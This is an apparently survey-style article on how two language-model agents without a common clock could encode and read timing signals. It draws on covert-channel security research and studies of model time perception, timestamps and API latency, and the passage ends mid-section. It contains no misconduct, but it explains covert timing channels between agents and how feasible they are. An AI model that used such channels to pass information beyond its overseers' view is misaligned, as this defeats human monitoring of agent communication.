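# How two AI agents without a common clock could agree on when a timing signal starts

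## What a shared time reference is

A timing signal conveys information through when events happen, regardless of what the events contain. In Morse code, for example, a telegraph line is either live or dead, and the operator tells a dot from a dash by how long the current lasts. Anyone who reads such a signal has to measure it against something, which raises the question of how language-model agents could do so. These agents are programs in which a language model reads messages, calls tools and writes replies, and they now exchange messages with one another. The model runs only when something calls it. Between calls it computes nothing, so it doesn't count the seconds that pass.

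A much simpler example is a pump controller in a cellar that sends identical pulses along a wire to a display panel upstairs. A gap of two seconds between pulses means that the tank is filling, and a gap of four seconds means that it is full. Each gap is a timing symbol, a unit of information carried by when an event happens or by the gap between two events. The wire delivers only pulses, so to measure the gaps the panel needs some process that continues between pulses, at a pace steady enough to tell two seconds from four. It also needs a rule for sorting the results, such as a threshold at three seconds. It does not need the time of day. Whatever process it measures the gaps against is its reference clock, which does not have to look like a clock.

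### Two clocks

The most careful analysis of shared time references comes from computer security research on covert channels. A covert channel carries information through a mechanism that nobody built for communication. For example, one program makes another wait, and the length of the wait conveys a bit. The analysis doesn't depend on secrecy, so it applies equally well to the pump.

Gligor (1993) distinguished channels that work through stored values from channels that work through a common time reference in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because a timing channel becomes a storage channel once a stored flag replaces reading the clock, as Gligor pointed out. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, had already questioned the division because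 some channels have aspects of both, and proposed a new model of timing channels.

*Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times* (Kohlbrenner and Shacham, 2016) credits Wray with a model of two clocks, which it calls the modulated clock and the reference clock. The modulated clock ticks faster or slower depending on the information, while the reference clock ticks at a consistent rate. The receiver reads the signal by comparing the two. In the cellar, the pulses are the modulated clock and the panel's timer is the reference clock.

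"Clock" is meant very broadly here. As Li, Gao and Reiter, in *StopWatch*, restate Wray, any sequence of observable events can serve. He found four sources of such sequences in a conventional computer:

- a simple loop of instructions that the processor repeats
- the traffic to and from memory
- input and output events, such as interrupts from a disk or a network card
- the hardware's real-time clock

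Kohlbrenner and Shacham give a homelier example, a video that plays at 60 frames a second. A program that checks which frame is showing can work out how much time has passed without ever asking for the time. In a patent on which Wray is a co-inventor, Hu, Kahn and colleagues, in *System and method for reducing timing channels in digital data processing systems*, describe a terminal that receives characters at a steady rate, so that the number of characters on the screen gives the time elapsed. (That example is worth keeping in mind, since a language model also produces text piece by piece.)

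The reference has to be independent of the timings it measures. Suppose the panel had no timer and counted time in pulses from the pump. Every gap would then measure exactly one pulse, however long it was, and the signal would be lost. Li and colleagues use this failure deliberately in their defence for shared computers. They replace the real time a virtual machine would read with a value that depends on how many instructions the machine has executed. Anything that delays the machine then delays its clock too, so the clock doesn't show the delay.

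Security writers differ over how much the two sides must share. *Time Protection* (2018) holds that a timing channel needs a common notion of time between the communicating parties, while Mantel and Sudbrock (2007) also count channels that involve only a process's local perception of time. The pump example suggests that both descriptions can be right. The controller needs a timer too, because it has to produce a two-second gap, and Hu and colleagues accordingly tie the rate of signalling to how precisely *both* processes can time intervals. But the two timers can be separate, unconnected devices that show different times, as long as they run at roughly the same speed.

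### Offset, skew, drift, delay and jitter

Freris, Graham and Kumar (2011), in *Fundamental Limits on Synchronizing Clocks Over Networks*, use the simplest model of an imperfect clock. At true time $t$ the clock reads

$$R(t) = a\,t + b.$$

The number $a$ is the skew, the ratio of this clock's speed to the speed of the clock chosen as the standard. The offset is the difference between the two clocks' readings at one moment, and $b$ is the offset at time zero.

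Suppose the controller's clock is exact and we count seconds from noon. The panel's clock is 5 seconds ahead at noon and runs 1% fast, so $a = 1.01$ and $b = 5$. Freris and colleagues note that real skews are very close to 1, but a larger skew makes the numbers easier to see. After 100 seconds the panel's clock reads 106, so the offset has grown from 5 seconds to 6, and this growth is called drift.

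Pulses also take time to arrive. Freris and colleagues use "delay" to mean all the time between when the sender timestamps a message and when the receiver does, so it includes waiting inside either machine as well as travel. Here the delay is usually 0.3 seconds, but the third pulse takes 0.5. Random variation like this is called jitter.

| Pulse | Sent | Delay | Arrives | Panel's clock reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
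| 1 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 100.3 | 106.303 |
| 2 | 102.0 | 0.3 | 102.3 | 108.323 |
| 3 | 106.0 | 0.5 | 106.5 | 112.565 |

The controller left gaps of 2 and 4 seconds, which the panel measured as 2.020 and 4.242 seconds. Both measurements fell on the correct side of the threshold, although the panel's clock was off by more than 6 seconds throughout.

The reason shows up when one reading is subtracted from the next. If the pulses leave at $s_1$ and $s_2$ and take $d_1$ and $d_2$ to arrive, then

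$$R_2 - R_1 = a\,[(s_2 - s_1) + (d_2 - d_1)].$$

The offset $b$ cancels, and so does any delay that both pulses share. Skew remains, but it only stretches every gap by the same 1%. With steady delays, the panel's clock could run almost 50% fast before a two-second gap crossed the three-second threshold, or almost 25% slow before a four-second gap fell below it. Jitter is a more serious problem because the difference between the two delays adds directly to the measured gap. If one pulse takes about a second longer to arrive than the pulse before it, the panel measures a short gap as a long one, and a better clock would not prevent this.

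### Order, relative time, absolute time

How much agreement two machines need depends on what the signal uses. Freris and colleagues distinguish three degrees of synchronization, and each implies the weaker ones.

The weakest shared time reference is agreement on the order of events. Suppose the tank has a low float switch and a high one. The water is rising if the low switch trips first and falling if the high one does. The panel can track this order with a logical clock, a counter that orders events without measuring the time between them. Even if every delay grew a thousandfold, the reading would still be correct as long as the two messages arrived in the order they were sent. But order conveys little information. Two distinguishable events have two possible orders and three have six, while identical pulses have only one, so order alone could not replace the gaps in the pump's code.

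To measure the gaps, the machines need relative synchronization, meaning a known ratio between their clock speeds. The receiver can then convert a duration from one clock's units into the other's. The pump's code is so coarse that clocks running at about the same speed are sufficient. A code with gaps of 2.00 and 2.01 seconds would fail on the same equipment, since a 1% skew turns the first into 2.02.

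Absolute synchronization, where all the clocks show the same time, is necessary when a pulse's meaning depends on when it is sent. Suppose the house has two pumps, and a pulse in the first half of a minute refers to pump A and a pulse in the second half to pump B. The controller sends a pulse about pump A at 26 seconds past noon. It arrives 0.3 seconds later, but the panel's clock reads about 31.6 seconds past, so the same offset that didn't affect the gaps makes the panel attribute the pulse to pump B.

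Whether two parties need a common clock depends on the code they use. Parties with unsynchronized clocks can use a code based on the gaps between signals, and parties with only counters can use one based on the order of signals.

### What a language-model agent has to measure with

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's operation into an active state, in which it processes input and generates a reply, and a standby state, in which it waits for input and computes nothing. Most agents use event-driven invocation, meaning the model runs when a message, a tool result or a schedule calls it, and stops once it has produced its tokens.

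Standby is therefore unlike the panel's wait for the next pulse, during which the panel's timer keeps running. If someone calls a model twice with exactly the same text, the model receives the same input whether the calls are a minute or a month apart. The model can compute the length of the gap only if the text includes information about it.

What the model does have is token time, progress counted in the tokens it reads or writes, as opposed to wall-clock time, the physical time on an ordinary clock. Wang and colleagues connect the two by a rate,

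$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V,$$

where $V$ is in seconds per token. For the model's own output, $V$ is fairly stable. At 0.02 seconds per token, a reply of 500 tokens takes 10 seconds, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested could make some use of this relation. For input it breaks down. A person may paste 500 tokens in one second or spend ten minutes composing them, and the token count is 500 either way.

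Even on the output side, Wray's condition of independence is a problem, because if the server stalls for a minute mid-reply, the model's token count stalls too. So the count, like the virtual clock that Li and colleagues built, tracks the model's own progress. The program that receives the tokens could detect the stall if it had its own timer. If the tokens did arrive at a steady rate, the program could also use them to time other things, like the characters on Hu and colleagues' terminal.

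That program is part of the software around the model, which is often confused with the model itself. This software includes a server that runs the model, code that decides when to call it, and usually a queue or log of messages. It runs on an ordinary computer and usually has access to a clock. It can record the time next to each message, give the model a tool that returns the time, or measure a gap itself and pass the result to the model. A model that subtracts one timestamp from another is relying on the software's measurements, but they are good enough for decoding a signal.

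But whether the timing survives depends on the software. Suppose an agent replaces the display panel and is called every ten minutes, when the queue delivers several hundred pulses in one batch. If the queue stamped each pulse on arrival, the agent can read the gaps of two and four seconds from the text. If it kept only the pulses, the agent gets their order but not the gaps. If the software stamps messages when it calls the model, the delay includes the wait for the call, which can be up to ten minutes, so the jitter is far larger than the gaps.

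"Without a common clock" can thus describe two different situations. If the agents' software timestamps every message using synchronized servers, the agents effectively have a common clock, regardless of what happens inside the models. Agreement is harder when the models receive the messages without any time information.

### Durations, beginnings and mutual agreement

Everything so far has mostly concerned one problem, how long an interval lasted. A receiver can solve it completely and still misread the message.

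Suppose the controller sends words of four gaps each, and repeats the word short-long-short-short. Someone switches the panel on just after the first gap of a word. The panel measures every gap correctly, but it groups them in fours from where it came in and reads long-short-short-short, which may be a different word. A more precise timer would not fix this. The panel has to identify which gap comes first, so the two machines need an event that both use as the start. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, met a similar difficulty on the sending side. He considered two processors whose clocks tick at random, independent intervals. A sender that cannot observe the receiver's ticks cannot determine when to start and stop each signal. Gray expected that it would have to signal much more slowly, but he did not manage to calculate the channel's capacity. Gligor observes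 that synchronization data can go inside the message itself, as the formatting bits of an Ethernet packet do, though this uses some of the channel's capacity.

The two parties can agree without knowing that they agree. The panel may read the controller's start marker correctly while the controller has no evidence that the panel was even switched on. Confirmation would require some signal from the panel back to the controller, which is why Gligor treats sender-to-receiver and receiver-to-sender synchronization separately. Common knowledge, a fact that all parties know, know that all know, and so on without end, requires far more than one confirmation. A display panel does not need it, but it matters when each side will act only if it is certain that the other will act too. An argument that two agents cannot reach that certainty does not by itself show that one of them cannot read the other's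 signal.

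## What language-model agents can tell about time, and how irregular their delays are

Unlike the display panel in the pump example, a language model has no timer, only the tokens it reads and writes. For an agent to read a timing signal, either the model has to estimate elapsed time from those tokens, or something outside the model has to time the signal and give the model the result. Either way, the signal must remain readable despite the delays added by the models and tools it passes through. Since 2025, researchers have measured how models judge time and how long model calls take, mostly in separate studies.

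### Judging duration from text

Wang and colleagues propose the token-time hypothesis, which holds that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer how much real time has passed from the length and order of the text. To test it, they asked the model under test to pick which chatbot reply in each of 300 pairs took longer to generate. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one was much longer.

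In the simplest version, the model saw only the text of the two replies and a statement that a single model had written both at a constant speed. Other versions added token counts or a log of when each reply began and ended. Wang and colleagues also made logs that contradicted the text by giving the longer reply a shorter duration, as can happen when one server is busier than another. In those cases, they counted the answer that matched the timestamps as correct. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

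| Model | Text only | With token counts | Timestamps that fit the length | Timestamps that contradict it | Contradicting timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
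| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

The scores in Wang and colleagues' test show that the models have learned that longer texts take longer to write, but the paper's conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time seems too strong. The model compares two finished texts, so no time has to pass for it during the test. A person could make the same comparison from two printed pages without a watch, and when token counts are supplied, the task is little more than comparing two numbers.

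The versions with contradictory timestamps matter more for timing signals, because a receiver has to judge a gap by the recorded times, however long or short the messages are. The two smallest models mostly judged by message length. Given both the contradictory log and the token counts, Qwen-2.5-7B picked the wrong reply in about seven pairs out of eight. The larger ordinary models did better but were still at or below chance, and they often answered wrongly even when the reasons they gave cited the timestamps. The last two models in the table, which are reasoning models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored between 94% and 99%. So some models available in early 2025 could read two durations from a log and say which was longer, at least when the question was explicitly about duration. Of the time-perception results discussed here, this is the closest to reading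 a timing symbol.

### Estimating its own running time

The test prompt supplied a constant speed, but a deployed model doesn't have this information. Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model's training data include how long tasks take people, and its prompt can include the current time, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time elapsed since it began a reply.

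That speed varies widely. In Garikaparthi's example, writing 200 tokens of code takes 4 seconds on an A100 (a data-centre graphics processor), 8 seconds through an online service, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card running a compressed model, or 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1 seconds per token. If two copies of one model used their tokens as clocks, one clock could run five times as fast as the other, a skew of 5. Hardware clocks have skews very close to 1. Some providers now also sell the same model at several speeds, so the model's name isn't enough to determine how fast it produces tokens.

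Garikaparthi tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o through their online services, and OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B on A100 GPUs. Each model received 68 tasks, ranging from a "hello world" program to an engine for matching text patterns. For each task, the model first estimated how many seconds it would need and then did the task, which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.11 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.60 times. The two smaller models guessed too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration.

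If this error were a constant ratio, it would be harmless skew, because anyone who knew the ratio could divide it out. The correlation between estimates and true durations therefore matters more than the size of the error. It was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o, so their longer estimates tended to go with longer tasks, but only loosely. The smaller models showed no significant correlation, so rescaling their estimates would not help.

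The models were also asked which of two tasks would take longer, which they might be able to judge even if they could not estimate either duration. They were nearly always right on randomly chosen pairs, but many of these pairs differed in duration by a factor of two to four, and crude rules such as "code takes longer than summaries" were often enough to rank them. Garikaparthi therefore assembled 26 pairs on which such rules would fail. In 11 of them, the task with the harder label finished sooner. For example, a model finished a "hard" coding task in 9.4 seconds and a "medium" logic puzzle in 10.1. GPT-5 ranked 2 of these 11 pairs correctly (18%).

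Garikaparthi takes this as evidence that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty, since guessing would produce a score this low only about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because there were only eleven pairs and the durations in the example are less than a second apart. If all four models had been guessing, the probability that at least one would score 2 or lower is about one in eight. The other three scored between 45% and 55%, which is what guessing produces. It's safer to conclude that none of the models could rank these pairs than that GPT-5 has a particular bias.

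Doing the task did not help the models much either. Asked immediately afterwards how long the reply had taken, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B came close, with 30 seconds for 27, but its estimates didn't rise and fall with the true durations, so the match was probably luck. A model can count the tokens in its finished reply, which is still in its context, but it can't convert that count into a duration without knowing how fast it produced them.

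Even a model that knew its exact generation rate could not use its own output to time incoming messages, because, as Wang and colleagues note, a model cannot take in new input while it is generating. Suppose an agent writes filler text at 0.02 seconds per token while it waits for the pump's next pulse. The pulse reaches the software around the model, but the model receives it only at the next call. To recover the length of the wait, the software would have to record which token the model was generating when the pulse arrived, so the software would be doing the timing instead of the model.

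### What models do with timestamps

Since the model cannot time incoming events, an agent has to rely on times that its software supplies. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied whether agents use these times sensibly. Their dataset, TicToc, consists of conversations between a user and an agent that can call tools. Typically, the agent looks up some information, time passes, and the user asks about the same thing again. The agent can then reuse the earlier result or call the tool again. The better choice depends on how long ago it looked and how quickly the information changes. A share price can be out of date within seconds, unlike the radius of the Earth.

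The dataset contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, each with a short, a medium and a long pause before the final question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly agreed. They scored the models by a normalized alignment rate,

$$\text{NAR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

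The first fraction measures how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to. The second measures how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that always called the tool would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, averaging 50%, the same as guessing.

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Without timestamps, most models scored close to 50% and the best scored just above 55%. The text of a conversation was the same whether the pause was short or long, so they could hardly have done better. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

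Timestamps made most of the models call tools more often, both when people wanted a call and when they did not, so the extra calls were largely indiscriminate. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models used the number of turns to roughly estimate how stale the information was. If so, they were substituting conversation length for wall-clock time even when the prompt included timestamps.

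Scores barely improved when the software calculated the length of the pause and gave it to the model, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces they wrote before answering, so they mostly seem not to have considered the time at all. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on part of the dataset produced large gains in the open models that Cheng and colleagues tried, none of which had more than 8 billion parameters.

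TicToc measures choices about tool use, which is a different skill from reading intervals, so the 65% is not a measure of timing accuracy. A model could calculate the length of a pause to the second and still make a different choice from the judges about whether to recheck a hotel's availability after two hours.

QwQ-32B compared durations almost perfectly in one study, yet every model in the other used elapsed time poorly. Any explanation is tentative because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. One difference is that Wang and colleagues asked about duration outright, whereas the users in TicToc leave the agent to realize that time matters. An agent instructed to read the gaps in a log would be in the easier situation, while one without that instruction could well overlook a pattern in the timestamps it is given.

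*AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, reviews earlier work and similarly concludes that access to the time is not enough, because agents still fail when they have timestamps.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried supplying the time without writing it in the prompt. A timestamp in text can be missing, buried in a long conversation, or contradicted by something the user wrote. They instead converted the elapsed time $\tau$, in seconds, into a list of 31 numbers,

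$$\chi(\tau) = [\sin(\tau/T_1), \cos(\tau/T_1), \ldots, \sin(\tau/T_{15}), \cos(\tau/T_{15}), \log(1+\tau)],$$

where the constants $T_k$ run from 2 seconds to a week. The waves work somewhat like the hands of a clock, with the fast ones distinguishing seconds and the slow ones distinguishing days. These numbers then adjust the model's internal state $h$ at a given layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha \odot (\gamma \odot h + \beta).$$

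Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are calculated from $\chi(\tau)$, $\odot$ means element-wise multiplication, and $\alpha$ is a learned gate. The gate starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did without the added parts. Siavoshian and colleagues left the original weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, unchanged and trained only the added parts.

The model then had to choose an action from a fixed set, given a description of the situation and the elapsed time. For example, it had to judge whether a stored copy of some data had expired, or whether a background job should be finished by now. It chose correctly 93% of the time. Without the elapsed time it scored 55%, and with the elapsed times shuffled among the questions it scored 33%, often choosing the action that would have been correct for the shuffled time. This is good evidence that the model used the elapsed time.

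The same model scored 99%, however, when Siavoshian and colleagues trained it on ordinary timestamps in the prompt. With injected time, accuracy was only 51% on questions about usage-quota rules, a type they had left out of the training. They say that ordinary code is more reliable for simple checks such as expiry dates. They also say that the model doesn't measure time, since an external clock supplies $\tau$. ChronoState only gives the model another way to receive that clock's reading.

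### How irregular the delays are

A clock reading can only be as accurate as the timing of the event that triggers it. If that event is a message an agent sends when its model finishes, the delay includes the time the model takes.

Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent the same question to hosted models once an hour from 23 to 27 July 2025. They sent the requests from a machine in Wisconsin and allowed up to 512 tokens of output. Their main comparison covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Chat, and four open models hosted by Together AI. Llama-3.1-405B took 6.50 seconds on its fastest call and 449.89 seconds on its slowest, 69 times as long for the same request.

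Not every service was this erratic. Bian and colleagues report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 3.71% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36.81% for GPT-4o and 135.21% for Llama-3.1-70B. The figure also varied with the caller's location. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 106.40% from Utah but 42.61% from South Carolina. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because one call an hour for five days yields only about 120 calls to each model, and a few extreme ones can dominate the result. Bian and colleagues suggest that the likely causes are queues for scarce processors and uneven performance in the cloud systems that host the models.

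GPT-4o's delays were shorter and more regular on OpenAI's priority tier, which costs more than the default service. In a comparison over three days in September 2025, the average delay was 9.39 seconds on the default service and 5.08 seconds on the priority tier. The coefficient of variation fell from 26.06% to 15.85%, and the standard deviation fell from about 2.4 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

To see what this would do to a timing signal, suppose that an agent relays the pump's pulses to the display panel and calls a hosted model to word each message. The panel measures the original gap plus the difference between two delays. If the delays have standard deviation $\sigma$, and successive delays have correlation $\rho$, the variance of that difference is

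$$\operatorname{Var}(d_2 - d_1) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If successive delays are unrelated, $\rho = 0$ and the typical error in a gap is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If a slow server tends to stay slow for a while, $\rho$ is closer to 1 and most of the delay cancels out. Bian and colleagues' figures come from hourly calls, which can't show whether delays a few seconds apart are related, so they could overstate the error in short gaps.

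*Attention Once Is All You Need* (Norgren, 2026) reports figures for newer models. In its benchmark, each system answered short questions, mostly yes-or-no, about a growing series of share prices. The next table combines these results with the GPT-4o figures. The typical gap errors are calculated from the published means and spreads, assuming that successive delays are unrelated.

| Model and source | Mean delay | Standard deviation | Typical error in a gap |
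|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default tier (Bian and colleagues) | 9.39 s | 2.45 s | 3.5 s |
| GPT-4o, priority tier (Bian and colleagues) | 5.08 s | 0.81 s | 1.1 s |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Norgren) | 3.96 s | 1.52 s | 2.1 s |
| GPT-4o-mini (Norgren) | 1.12 s | 0.42 s | 0.6 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Norgren) | 2.63 s | 0.26 s | 0.4 s |
| GPT-5.2 (Norgren) | 0.93 s | 0.21 s | 0.3 s |

The pump's code has a threshold of three seconds and tolerates an error of one second. If the errors followed a bell curve, the panel would misread roughly two gaps in five with GPT-4o on the default tier, barely better than guessing, and about one in five on the priority tier. But the delays of model calls do not always prevent timing at the scale of seconds. GPT-5.2's fastest and slowest answers in Norgren's test were only 0.9 seconds apart, so delays in that range could not have pushed any gap across the threshold.

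That is a good sign that the timing could survive, but the evidence is slight. Norgren's company sells a competing system that the benchmark was designed to show off. The prompts also grew from about 2,600 to 14,800 tokens during the test, which may explain some of the measured spread and make the services look less regular than they are. But the benchmark ran for only 15 rounds, too few to catch rare delays like the one of 450 seconds.

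The long average delay causes a separate problem. On the default tier, GPT-4o takes over nine seconds on average, and several more pulses arrive in that time. If the agent handles the pulses one at a time, a queue builds up, and the gap between two outgoing messages becomes the time the second call takes instead of the original gap. If the agent makes the calls in parallel, a later message can overtake an earlier one. Assuming unrelated delays that again follow a bell curve, this would happen to more than a quarter of pulses sent two seconds apart.

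### Delays that are long, rare or systematic

The other measurements from 2026 show why a single standard deviation gives an incomplete picture. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) tested software for running models on one's own hardware. In one condition, the median delay before the first token was 0.52 seconds and the 95th percentile was 12.5 seconds. Most requests in such a system start almost at once, but a minority get stuck behind other work, so a signal could look perfectly regular until one of its requests was held up. In an overloaded system in the same study, the median was 63.3 seconds and the 95th percentile was only 2.2 times as long. Those delays vary much less in proportion to the median, but the pump's code depends on differences in seconds, and the two figures are more than a minute apart.

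How often calls are slow depends on which company runs the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, used logs from the last quarter of 2025 to compare companies that host the same open models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B. Some providers had slow responses in fewer than 0.3% of calls, while others approached 5%. However, the threshold for a "slow" response is not public, and several of the researchers belong to the team whose service collected the data, which they declare as a potential conflict of interest. The researchers also found that several models began responding faster in the weeks after a provider first offered them, so even an agent's careful estimate of a service's typical delay would go out of date.

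Some variation in delay comes from how someone uses the model. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports the median time to the first token at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In one scenario, GPT-5 took 0.9 seconds at minimal effort, 5.3 at low, 9.4 at medium and 22.3 at high. Even with the setting fixed at high, the medians ranged from 22.3 to 52.6 seconds across two scenarios and two turns of conversation. Here the delay depends on the question as well as the state of the server. This variation isn't random in the way jitter is, but a receiver who doesn't know the question or the setting cannot correct for it.

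Delays also depend on hardware and model size. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) found median delays per turn from 0.26 seconds, for Llama-3.1-8B on a local processor, to 1.74 seconds, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 through its online service. The model can also change without notice if agents reach it through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to models run by others, because a gateway can substitute one model for another. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that such switching usually makes delays more variable and can split them into two or more clusters. The gap between messages would jump suddenly whenever one message went through a fast model and the next through a slow one.

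Tools add their own delays. Bian and colleagues ran an agent on 30 tasks that required looking things up on real websites. The median time to fetch and read a site's front page was about 6 seconds, with a long tail of slower cases, and the web accounted for as much as 53.7% of the total running time. In Garikaparthi's multi-step tasks, where the agents could run commands and edit files, the models' advance estimates of their own running time were off by a factor of 5 to 10. If an agent calls a tool before sending each message, the tool's irregular delays make the messages reach the receiver at irregular times.

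All of this variation is accidental, and an operator could add more on purpose. None of the studies establishes a maximum delay that a receiver could rely on, though a guaranteed maximum would be useful even if it were long.

### What has not been measured

The models of late 2026 may handle time better. The strongest model in Garikaparthi's tests was GPT-5, from August 2025, and the models in the duration-judgment test were older. The newest hosted models with latency figures above are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training on TicToc brought large gains even to small models, so poor use of elapsed time looks more like a gap in training than a permanent limitation. But models do no computation between calls, and better training would not change that.

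More importantly, none of these studies had one agent read the intervals between another agent's messages. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) describes several recent benchmarks that come close. They include PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which check whether an agent remembers to act when a clock it is monitoring reaches the right time, and TIMEBench, where deadlines expire during a break in the conversation. In all of these, the time comes from a clock or a calendar, and no other agent encodes anything in it. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) examines whether language models share human illusions about time when they judge durations.

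In a direct test, one program would send an agent identical messages at intervals drawn from a known set. The receiving agent's software would timestamp the messages in some trials and not in others, and the experimenter would count how many intervals the agent identified. Until somebody runs this test, any figure for how well agents read timing is an inference from related tasks.

### What timestamps and tools change

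Delays distort a timing measurement only if they occur before the clock is read. If the receiving software timestamps each message on arrival, the recorded gaps are the same whether the receiving model then takes 6 seconds or 450 to respond. The sending model's irregular delays still affect the gaps if each message goes out as soon as that model finishes. If the sending software instead releases messages on its own timer, only the network's irregular delays affect the gaps.

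The sender's software could also write the sending time into each message. The times would then be part of the content, a stored value in Gligor's sense, and the agent would read them like any other number in the text. Neither delays in transit nor the moment of arrival would matter.

A tool that returns the current time is less useful than timestamps on arrival, because it only gives the time at which the agent calls it. An agent can time its own work by checking the clock before and after, provided it thinks to do so. The agents in Garikaparthi's multi-step tasks had a command line and Python, either of which can return the time, but GPT-4o still estimated that tasks that had run for ten minutes took 30 seconds. The tool also can't show when an event happened while the model was idle. If a pulse arrives at noon and the model next runs at ten past, the tool returns 12:10.

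Some systems also discard timing because the model doesn't need it. In *SEMA*, Meng and Li (2026) propose sending speech and screenshots to agents in compact bursts. Calls between people use buffers to smooth out jitter, since listeners notice uneven playback. Meng and Li leave the buffers out because, they argue, a model processes an ordered sequence of tokens and has no internal clock. In their own simulations of the design, the compressed data preserved most of the accuracy on ordinary tasks. The bursts keep the order of events but change the gaps between deliveries. Each packet's header does carry a timestamp, so the receiving software could still preserve the timing by passing the timestamps on to the model.

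Timestamps can replace the sense of duration that a model lacks, but only if the agent uses them, and the TicToc results suggest that it often won't unless told to. Timestamps also record a late event as accurately as a punctual one, and they don't show where a message begins.

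## Clock drift and the limits of synchronizing by messages

A timestamp is a reading of one computer's clock. If one machine records when a message left and another records when it arrived, the two times can be compared only if someone knows how the clocks differ. The machines can try to find this out by exchanging messages, but messages take time to arrive, and measuring the one-way delay requires clocks that already agree.

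### How fast clocks drift apart

The pump example used the affine clock model, $R(t) = at + b$, with skew $a$ and initial offset $b$. Subtracting the true time gives the offset at any later moment:

$$R(t) - t = (a-1)\,t + b.$$

The first term is the drift. Engineers usually give $a-1$ in parts per million (ppm), and 1 ppm is a millionth of a second per second. A clock that runs 50 ppm fast has a skew of 1.00005 and gains

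$$50 \times 10^{-6} \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.3 \text{ seconds a day.}$$

The display panel's clock, which ran 1% fast, was two hundred times worse than this. *Synchronizing Clocks*, lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives a drift of about 10 ppm for a cheap quartz oscillator, or 0.9 seconds a day. A ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates on a chip, can be off by 10%, or 2.4 hours a day.

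How often a clock needs resetting depends on the drift and on how good each reset is. Suppose a reset leaves an error of $e_0$, and the two clocks then move apart by at most $\rho$ seconds per second. After a time $T$ the error is at most $e_0 + \rho T$, so to stay within a limit $E$ the machines have to reset at least once every

$$T = \frac{E - e_0}{\rho}.$$

At 50 ppm, with resets that are accurate to 10 milliseconds, this gives:

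| Largest error allowed | Time between resets |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.5 hours |
| 100 ms | 30 minutes |
| 20 ms | 200 seconds |

If each clock can be wrong by 50 ppm in either direction, one may run fast while the other runs slow. Then $\rho$ is 100 ppm and the intervals halve. According to *The Accuracy of the Clock Synchronization Achieved by TEMPO in Berkeley UNIX* (1989), the accuracy of *TEMPO*, the program that synchronized clocks in Berkeley UNIX, likewise depends linearly on the drift rate and on the interval between synchronizations. It also depends on the network's delays.

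A machine can also correct its clock's speed, which reduces $\rho$ itself. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) does both. *On Borrowed Time* (Beverly and Rye, 2026) calls it the de facto mechanism for synchronizing clocks across the Internet. The current standard, *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010), puts the accuracy at a few tens of milliseconds even when a machine checks the time only every 36 hours. Over that period, an uncorrected speed error of 50 ppm would put the clock off by 6.5 seconds. To stay within 30 milliseconds, the machine must correct its clock's speed to within about 0.2 ppm.

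Drift is therefore fairly easy to control if a machine can occasionally read a better clock. But no schedule of resets can reduce its clock's error below $e_0$, the error in the reading itself.

### Reading another machine's clock

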